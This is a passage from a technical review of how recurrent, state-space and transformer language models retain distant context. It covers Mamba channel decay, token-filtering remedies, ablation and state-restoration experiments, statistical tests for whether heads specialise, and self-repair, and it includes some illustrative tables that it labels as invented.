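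The formula gave time constants below 10 tokens for over 90% of the units in an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, which had the same design as the one in the 2018 experiment. No unit's time constant exceeded about 150 tokens. The 2018 network nevertheless used about 150 tokens of context on Penn Treebank text, so a small minority of slow units may have carried much of the distant information.

Units that each forget exponentially can together forget much more slowly. Mahto and colleagues showed that the average of $e^{-t/T}$ over many units falls as the power law $(t+1)^{-d}$ if their time constants follow the distribution

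$$P(T)\propto T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T}.$$

Fixing the middle layer's time constants to a distribution of this kind lowered test perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 61.4 to 59.7. For words that occur fewer than 100 times in the training text, perplexity fell from 2,253 to 2,101.

Removing words from the input changed the units' states, and the change faded more slowly in groups of units with longer time constants, as the formula predicts. In a separate test, disabling 50 units at a time showed that units with time constants of 20 to 300 tokens mattered most for rare words, and the fastest units mattered most for the most common words. Neither test shows whether the rare words depended on the *old* information in the slow units.

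### How much of its context Mamba uses

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, measured how far back Mamba's channels reach. Expanding the recurrence turns a channel's output at position $i$ into a weighted sum of its inputs, in which input $j$ has the weight

$$\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j.$$

The model computes $C_i$ from token $i$, and $C_i$ determines how the state contributes to the output. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is an implied attention score, although it can be negative and the scores need not sum to one. Ben-Kish and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores at the last token, rescaled them to sum to one, and calculated a mean distance as for an attention head. They preferred this to a measure based on gradients, which also depends on the loss, the task and the correct answer. In models with 80 million parameters, the distance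 averaged over all channels and layers rose as the input grew, but fell sharply as a share of the input length.

The falling share is weak evidence of a failure, because the share also falls in a channel that forgets at a constant rate. If the channel with $A=-0.01$ writes and reads every token equally strongly, its mean distance is 687 tokens in an input of 2,000, or 34% of the length. In an input of 16,000 tokens, the mean distance is 1,000, or 6%.

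The sums of the step sizes are better evidence. In most layers of a model with 130 million parameters, the sum grew in proportion to the input length, as it would if the average step size were constant. Ben-Kish and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in layers 16 and 17, which reached farthest back. These layers therefore forgot more per token on longer inputs.

Their remedy, DeciMamba, removes the tokens with the smallest step sizes before they enter the long-range layers. After fine-tuning on 2,000-token inputs, the ordinary model always found a hidden passkey in inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, found it 80% of the time at 16,000, and never found it at 32,000. With DeciMamba, the same model always found it in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

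### Local and global channels

Ye and colleagues examined the implied attention scores channel by channel, whereas DeciMamba removes tokens from whole layers. They counted a token as within a channel's receptive field if its score exceeded 0.001. Their main illustration shows five channels from layer 12 of Mamba-130M on one sequence of 2,000 tokens. Three channels reached only nearby tokens, and two reached across the whole sequence. On a sequence of 16,000 tokens, those two no longer reached the beginning. Another 48 channels, sampled at random, showed the same range of behaviour.

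They call the two kinds local and global, and attribute Mamba's failure on long inputs to the total decay in the global channels. To sort all the channels, they calculate the total decay over the training length and classify a channel as global if

$$\prod_{k=1}^{L}\bar A_k>\theta.$$

What they call a "channel" contains several state numbers with different decay rates, so they average the product over these numbers before comparing the result with the threshold $\theta$.

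Their method, LongMamba, then filters tokens in the global channels only. If a token's step size is below a cutoff, the channel skips the token without decaying or updating its state. Ye and colleagues set the cutoff for each channel and input length so that the total decay over the long input roughly matches the decay over the training length. In the example with $A=-0.01$, the filter has to reduce the sum of the step sizes over 16,000 tokens from 1,600 to 200. Because it removes the smallest steps first, it would skip more than 14,000 of the tokens.

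The method needs no retraining. The table gives average scores on LongBench-E, a version of LongBench that groups tasks by length. The half-lives are for a channel exactly at the threshold, assuming it decays steadily over the model's training length.

| Model | Threshold θ | Half-life at the threshold | Original score | With LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 10⁻³⁰ | 20 tokens | 8.4 | 17.3 |
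| Mamba2-1.3B | 0.05 | 463 tokens | 8.2 | 17.3 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid with attention) | 0.00001 | 241 tokens | 11.4 | 17.8 |

DeciMamba scored 13.4 on the first model. On books, all three original models had perplexities above 40 once the input was well past 10,000 tokens, while LongMamba kept perplexity below 20 up to 60,000 tokens. LongMamba also raised Zamba2's average accuracy on RULER from 2.7% to 13.8% at 32,000 tokens. On one RULER task, finding a passkey hidden in essays, accuracy rose from 0% to 73%.

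Ye and colleagues chose the thresholds by their scores on LongBench-E, so the gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated. The choice mattered little, though. For Mamba2-1.3B, thresholds from 0.075 down to 0.00001 gave scores between 14.9 and 17.3, all far above the original 8.2. The score also varied little when they set the cutoffs with ten different sets of sample texts (standard deviation 0.42).

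### What the gains leave open

The thresholds make "global" a loose term. In Mamba-1.4B, a channel that loses half its state every 20 tokens can count as global. A threshold will also divide any collection of channels into two groups, whether or not there are two distinct kinds.

Even a channel that decays very slowly may contribute no information from distant inputs. Slow decay lets it retain old information, but the model may have written nothing useful to it, or later layers may not use its output. The implied attention score includes how strongly the channel writes and reads, but not the size of the input $x_j$ or what later layers do with the output.

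LongMamba's gains provide some causal evidence, because Ye and colleagues changed only the channels they had classified as global. However, they did not apply the same filter to local channels or to an equal number of random ones, so the gains don't show that the choice of channels mattered. The comparison with DeciMamba can't replace these controls, because the two methods also differ in which layers they alter and how they choose tokens.

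The gains also don't show that the filter works by preserving old information. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that recurrent models fail on long inputs because their states take on values that never occurred in training. In the smallest Mamba-2 model, the standard deviation of the state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. A filter that skips most of the tokens would also keep the state closer to the range it had in training.

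Their main measurement is a truncation test. Effective Remembrance compares the model's predicted probabilities $q$ from the full input with those it gives after losing the first $t$ tokens:

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t)=\tfrac12\sum_{w}\big|q(w\mid x_{0:T})-q(w\mid x_{t:T})\big|.$$

The measure ranges from 0, for no change, to 1. On inputs four times the training length, the models that failed had high values even when the missing tokens were very far back. This held for Mamba and gated linear attention, a related recurrent design. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that these models depend too much on the earliest tokens, which seems to contradict the decay explanation.

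Removing the first tokens also reduces the number of updates to the state, so a large change doesn't show that the model remembers what those tokens said. Replacing them with unrelated text of the same length, the usual control for truncation, would keep the number of updates fixed. If the predictions then barely changed, the content would have decayed and the harm would come from the accumulated state. Both explanations could also hold, in different channels.

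Two other remedies don't require sorting channels. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training for 500 steps, starting each sequence from the final state of a different one. This allowed models trained on 2,000-token sequences to handle sequences of 128,000 tokens. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) improved performance on long inputs by rescaling $A$, and found that this could work better than rescaling the step sizes.

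### Disabling channels and changing what they store

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, tested slow channels in Falcon Mamba 7B. They gave the model a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. They counted a channel as slow if more than 70% of its state numbers retained at least 70% of their value to the end of the list. In the three layers with the most slow channels, they set the decay factor to zero at the first statement, which erased what those channels held at that point.

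Wiping the slow channels sharply reduced recall of the first statement, while wiping the same number of random channels had little effect. This is the most direct evidence that slow channels carry old information a model uses. However, the random control was a weak comparison because most channels would have lost the first statement long before the question. The distances were short, at about 130 tokens for 32 statements. Airlangga and colleagues also selected the channels from only one input. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the effect was weaker with 32 statements, probably because the model already recalled the first one poorly.

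*Beyond Semantics* (2025) selected channels by a gradient-based score of their contribution to recall. Disabling the top 5 to 10% reduced recall more than disabling random channels, but a high-scoring channel doesn't necessarily have a long memory.

A model can fail to use distant information for reasons other than forgetting it. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, trained a small model to recall pairs of tokens that always came at the start of the input. It was correct 99.7% of the time when the pairs came at the start but only 15.4% when they came at the end, because it had learned to rely on their position.

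Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found that a model can fail to store information in the first place. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model a person's name, then a phone book with 150 entries, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model needed to retain only one entry. Even so, its accuracy on long phone books more than doubled when the word "target" preceded the right entry.

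They then copied the step sizes at the number's ten digits from the version with the marker into the version without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the level without the marker. Multiplying the original step sizes at those digits made recall nearly perfect. The later tokens and the values of $A$ were the same throughout, so the model could retain the number over that distance once it had written the number strongly enough.

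Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, instead looked for earlier words in the model's state. Their method uses derivatives to estimate which words a state makes the model more likely to output. Towards the end of lists of 80 words, an average of 7.5 earlier words were among the top five candidates in at least one layer of Mamba-1, and 6.7 in Mamba-2. The method didn't always find the information the model used. Mamba-2 correctly answered a question that depended on the month of May, although "May" was never among the top 100 candidates from its state. The method also reads each layer's state as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the slow channels held the words.

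### Restoring the original state of a channel

These experiments each cover part of what a claim about long-range channels needs. A fuller test would replace distant text, find the channels whose states still differ much later, and check whether restoring those states repairs the predictions:

1. Choose targets and make a second version of each text with different distant text of the same length. Keep the last 1,000 tokens before the target the same, for example.
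2. Run the model on both versions. Record each channel's state at several distances after the altered text, and calculate the average difference between the versions. This is context swapping, as in the LSTM experiments, applied to channels.
3. Run the altered version again. Partway through the unchanged text, say 500 tokens after the alteration, set a group of channels to their states from the original run, then let the model continue.
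4. Measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.

The second step also checks the decay formula. In the first layer, both runs have the same inputs and step sizes after the altered text, except for the first few tokens, where a short convolution still mixes in altered ones. After those tokens, the difference in a state shrinks by exactly the product of the decay factors. In higher layers, the inputs themselves can still differ because lower layers pass on old information. A fast channel there may therefore differ between the runs for hundreds of tokens, even though it retains nothing for long.

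For the fourth step, the share of the loss that returns is

$$R=\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{altered}}-\text{loss}_{\text{restored}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{altered}}-\text{loss}_{\text{original}}}.$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for the score of the correct answer. In a small Mamba model, copying the output of a late layer at the answer position recovered over 97% of the difference on two synthetic tasks. Copying a whole layer so close to the output doesn't show which channels carried the information there.

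Suppose the loss is 3.00 nats on the original text and 3.10 on the altered text. The results for the restored channels are invented.

| Channels restored | Loss (nats) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest tenth | 3.03 | 70% |
| Random tenth | 3.09 | 10% |
| Fastest tenth | 3.10 | 0% |
| All channels in all layers | 3.00 | 100% |

In a pure Mamba model, the last row must be 100%, provided the experimenter also restores the few recent inputs that the convolutions hold. Nothing else carries information forward, so any other result means the code has an error. In a hybrid model, the attention layers can still read the altered text, and the shortfall from 100% shows how much of the effect depends on them.

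Restoring a fast channel immediately after the altered text could recover much of the loss, because the channel may hold information that it is about to pass to a slow one. Restoring it 500 tokens later tests whether it carries the information at that distance. If slow channels are responsible for long-range memory, their share of the recovery should grow as channels are restored farther from the altered text.

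The experimenter should choose a random group whose states differ between the two runs as much as the slow group's do, because restoring channels that barely changed can't recover much. The experimenter should also run the reverse test, putting states from the altered run into the original one, as Yarden and colleagues did with step sizes. Channels, like attention heads, can interact, so the shares for different groups may not add up to 100%.

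Testing channels in groups also takes fewer runs. The Mamba-2 model that Yarden and colleagues tested has 56 layers with 128 heads each, and all the state values in a head share one decay factor. Testing the 7,168 heads in ten groups, sorted by decay factor, takes ten restored runs per text instead of 7,168.

Beyond the training length, replacing the distant text may barely change the loss, which makes the ratio meaningless. In that case, the useful result is the effect of the swap itself. If replacing the first 14,000 of 16,000 tokens doesn't change the loss but removing them lowers it, the model has lost their content, and the state they left behind is making its predictions worse.

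## Deciding whether a head or channel is specialised for long range

Researchers often sort components into types, such as local and global channels, or retrieval heads and all other heads. Finding that some components reach farther than others doesn't justify this, because almost any measurement will vary between components. A claim that some components handle distant context and others do not should pass four checks:

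1. The measured reach is stable across texts, split points and random seeds.
2. The pattern is absent, or different, in an untrained network.
3. The components fall into separate groups instead of one smooth spread.
4. Disabling the long-range components hurts predictions that need distant text more than it hurts other predictions, and more than disabling matched components from the same layers does.

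### Stability and training

Results for the LSTM units studied by Chien and colleagues were fairly stable across texts and split points, with correlations above 0.8. It is harder to get two different measures to agree. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used two measures to find the heads that retrieve a hidden code. One counted how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the code from the position just before the answer. The other used attention to the code from the answer's own tokens. When the measures were used to produce lists of equal length, the two lists shared about 64% of their heads in OLMo 2 and 36% in Qwen2.5 (Jaccard overlaps of 47% and 22%).

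"Stable across seeds" can refer to the seed used to sample test texts or the seed used to train the model. With a new sample of texts, the same components should rank highest. After retraining from a new random start, a particular head has no counterpart in the new network, so the experimenter can compare only the overall distribution, such as how many components have a long reach and in which layers.

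Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the pattern comes from the design. This matters especially for state-space models, because developers usually give the channels a range of decay rates before training starts. An untrained network can therefore already have slow and fast channels. The trained model may still use the slow ones, but their existence isn't evidence that training made the channels specialise.

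Checkpoints saved during training are more informative than the untrained network alone. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used them to study a different pattern, in which each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent cancellation 5% of the way through training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, then strengthened and spread. The model therefore learned the pattern before any fine-tuning.

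### One group or two

A threshold divides any set of components in two, as LongMamba's does with channels, even if the components form a single smooth group. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,024 heads have a median reach of 50 tokens, and that the base-10 logarithm of reach follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. On that scale, a threshold of 500 tokens is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, so it labels 4.8% of the heads, or 49 of them, as long-range. Bayram labelled a similar share, between 4 and 9%, as retrieval heads in four real models. A small percentage of heads above a threshold is therefore not evidence that those heads are a separate type.

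A measure can also make heads appear to fall into separate groups when they don't. In Qwen2.5, 86% of heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero, but the score counts only a head's largest attention weight, so a head that always gave its second-largest weight to the code would also score zero. Measuring each head's total attention on the code would show whether there is a gap between these heads and the rest.

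A plot of the logarithm of reach is a good first check for separate groups. Patrawala and colleagues plotted a different quantity, the similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers, and found a large peak near −0.2, a smaller one near +0.1 and a valley around −0.1. They set their threshold in the valley, which is much easier to defend than a round number on a smooth slope. The number of visible peaks can depend on the width of the bars in the plot, so a formal test is also useful.

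Hartigan's dip test measures how far the data are from the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$D=\min_{F\ \text{single-peaked}}\ \max_x\,|F_n(x)-F(x)|.$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of components with a value of at most $x$, and $F$ is the same share for a single-peaked distribution. The experimenter calculates $D$ for many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. If the real data give a larger $D$ than 95% of these samples, a single peak is unlikely.

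The dip test can miss groups that overlap. Two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ produce two peaks only if their centres are more than $2\sigma$ apart. A mixture test can detect closer groups:

1. Fit the data with one group, then with two, and record how much the second group improves the fit.
2. Generate 1,000 artificial datasets from the fitted one-group curve.
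3. Fit one and two groups to each artificial dataset.
4. Count how often the second group improves the fit as much as it did in the real data.

The one-group curve must be able to lean to one side. Otherwise, the test may split a single lopsided group in two.

Both tests treat the components as independent, but heads in the same layer share their inputs and often behave alike. Two peaks might therefore represent early and late layers rather than separate types of head. In a related comparison, Bayram found that retrieval heads differed from other heads in the size of their query weights by about half a standard deviation in both Llama 2 and OLMo 2. Bayram then tested this difference against chance by shuffling the "retrieval" labels within each layer. The p-value was 0.0001 for OLMo 2 but 0.43 for Llama 2, so the difference in Llama 2 could easily have come from which layers the retrieval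 heads were in. To remove layer differences when studying reach, the experimenter can subtract each layer's average before looking for groups.

### Disabling matched components

Suppose an experimenter disables ten heads that seem to be long-range, then ten matched heads from the same layers. The table shows made-up figures for the increase in loss, in nats. Distant-copy tokens are words that last occurred far back in the text.

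| Disabled heads | Distant-copy tokens | Other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "long-range" heads | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Ten matched heads | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The specific effect is

$$(0.09-0.01)-(0.02-0.01)=0.07\ \text{nats}.$$

Subtracting the rise in loss on other tokens removes the general damage from losing ten heads. Subtracting the matched heads' result allows for the possibility that disabling any ten heads disrupts distant-copy tokens more than other tokens. If disabling the "long-range" heads had also raised the loss on other tokens by 0.09, the specific effect would be −0.01, and the heads would be important for prediction in general.

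The other tokens should include words that last occurred nearby. If disabling the heads also raised the loss by 0.09 on words repeated within the last 50 tokens, they would be copying heads that work at any distance. This could be true of retrieval heads, because Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadMem* that the heads they detected work by matching tokens, which doesn't require the match to be far away.

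*Thought Anchors* (2025) matched its control heads by layer. In each layer where it disabled $k$ heads of interest, the control disabled $k$ other heads chosen at random. Some late layers had too few other heads, so the control there used the lowest-scoring heads, including some from the group of interest. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) averaged over three matched control sets. More sets are better if each run takes little compute. The p-value is $(b+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of control sets and $b$ is the number that did at least as much damage as disabling the heads of interest. With three sets it can't fall below 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets.

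Matching control heads by layer may not be enough if the way the tested heads were selected guarantees that disabling them does some damage. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) selected heads that directly raised the score of the correct answer, so disabling them was bound to lower it. As a control, it used heads from the bottom of the ranking, whose direct contributions were just as large in absolute size. Disabling the top 50 heads brought retrieval close to zero in most of the models, while disabling the bottom 50 did no more harm than disabling random heads.

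Bayram reports the starkest contrast, in which disabling 87 retrieval heads reduced recall of the hidden code from 100% to zero and disabling 87 random heads had no effect. RoPE rotates some dimensions of the query and key vectors slowly, and these can distinguish positions that are far apart. In a finer test, zeroing the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads cut recall to 18%, compared with 98% for 32 random dimensions. Zeroing the slowest dimensions in other heads in the same layers had no effect.

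### Why a real role can stay hidden

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in GPT-2 small that compensate for one another's removal. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to predict "Mary". Normally, Mary's logit (the model's score for a token before scores are converted into probabilities) is 2.57 higher than John's. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the name changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

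Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's importance twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranking heads by the increase. This identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

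Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model by removing one layer's attention output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up about 70% of the drop in the logit. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so dropout had not taught it to compensate.

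Self-repair also occurs when an experimenter removes a single head on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. In several model families, repair was common in the later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

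Some of this repair happens because a transformer rescales its final activation vector to a standard size before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Other repair comes from components that normally lower the prediction's score. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. When the main name-supplying heads are removed, these two have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John task to them.

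Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They gradually changed the signal from one or two important neurons while four models judged statements true or false. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on $\lambda$, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A component with a negative slope counteracts the signal. Of 81 later components, 52 had a clearly negative slope and 16 a clearly positive one. If the contribution is linear in $\lambda$, a component with a negative slope was already counteracting the signal before the damage and does so less when the signal weakens, rather than switching on in response to the damage.

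This works well for suppression but may not cover every backup. On the Mary-and-John task, three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test did not follow the line. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of repair on the same task. After they removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by known suppressing heads, 0.51 from changes in all the other components, and 0.14 from rescaling.

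Gupta and colleagues also found that larger models repaired less of the damage from removing heads. They compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, so its margin ended slightly larger than before. The 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5. The small model had more suppression to relax, equal to 25% of its normal margin compared with 5% in the large one. The same ablation can therefore make equally important heads look useless in a small model and important in a large one.

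The overall repair can be small even when individual heads respond strongly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the damage was somewhat greater, and the other heads' changes added up to only 0.07 logits. Yet when Gupta and colleagues prevented the most helpful heads from responding, the damage grew by 0.30. Some heads may have responded in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

These studies used short prompts or ordinary text, so their percentages may not apply to information from thousands of tokens back. They show that a null result from disabling one component is weak evidence. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that disabling heads thought to resolve ambiguous words clearly hurt a model with 14 million parameters but had very little effect on one with 410 million. The larger model might have had backups, or the experimenters might have missed the heads that mattered. Disabling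 larger groups of heads would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why removal can invent a role

A head that produces the same output on every text carries no information about the context, but later layers have learned to work with that output. Setting the output to zero gives those layers activations they never received in training, and the loss may rise sharply. If it does, the head will seem important for whatever the test measured.

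*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation from one text to another. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, so it removes only the variation. It would leave the constant head unchanged and correctly show no effect. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another text, which is a realistic value but carries information from the wrong text.

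Ahmad and colleagues put all three methods on one scale, which they call the dose. Let $a$ be a unit's activation on the original text, $a'$ its activation on a matched text that differs only in the information of interest, and $m$ their midpoint. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of +1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation on the matched text, and 0 is the midpoint between them. For a test of distant context, the matched text would have the same recent part but a different distant part. Suppose the activation is 3 on the original text and 1 on the matched text (all values in this example are invented).

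| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the matched text | 1 | −1 |
| Average over many texts | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Output on an unrelated text | 6 | +4 |

In this example, replacing the unit's output with its average leaves half the signal in place, replacing it with zero reverses the signal and doubles its strength, and replacing it with the output on unrelated text makes the signal four times as strong. These replacements could all be called "removing the unit", but they give very different results. The output on the matched text is the best replacement for a long-range test because it changes only what the unit derives from distant text.

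Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation also disturbs the final rescaling more than mean or resample ablation does. On the tokens where one head contributed most, rescaling magnified the remaining activations 100% of the time with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation. However, resample ablation has to be repeated with different texts because the result depends on the replacement text. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 other prompts and still describe the method as noisy.

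The choice of replacement values matters most when the experimenter replaces a large part of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zeros, averages and outputs from another input. Results from the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when the experiment removed a selected set of components. When it kept only that set and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with outputs from another input. Zeros preserved the prediction most often because they also removed the components that opposed it.

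Mean ablation has its own weakness. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that zero and mean ablation produced effects in the same direction but of different sizes in GPT-2 small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another option, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the loss lowest, so any remaining damage can't come from a badly chosen constant. A claim of specialisation is more convincing if it holds under at least two of these methods.

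### Grades or types

A graded measure is usually better for describing how a network works. A 500-token threshold gives different labels to heads that reach 490 and 510 tokens, but the same label to heads that reach 510 and 50,000. Reporting each component's reach and its specific effect when disabled, both with error bars, avoids this problem. It also allows for components whose behaviour changes with the text, and for interactions like those that made BOSCH choose different heads as the number of restricted heads grew.

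Engineers, however, often need a yes-or-no decision about whether a head keeps the keys and values of old tokens in memory, and a cutoff can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Ghaddar and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.3 at finding hidden facts when half of its heads, chosen by the best ranking, had short windows, but only 19.0 when alternate layers had them instead. Even an imperfect division of heads therefore preserved most of the ability.

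Ma and colleagues used a cutoff to build a compact memory for Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked its 1,024 heads by how much attention each head directed from questions to their answers, and stored compressed keys for only the top 16. These keys took up 448 bytes per token, about 290 times less than the model's full store of keys and values. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the 16 heads selected a set of 2,048 tokens that included the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for a standard keyword search. Engineers can adjust the cutoff to fit the available memory, and the method doesn't require heads below it to be different in kind from those above it.

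Such labels still need testing in the model where they will be used. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of retrieval heads at a low precision of four bits per number. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 55% of the heads' lost contribution showed up as damage to the answer, compared with 91% in the 12-billion-parameter model.
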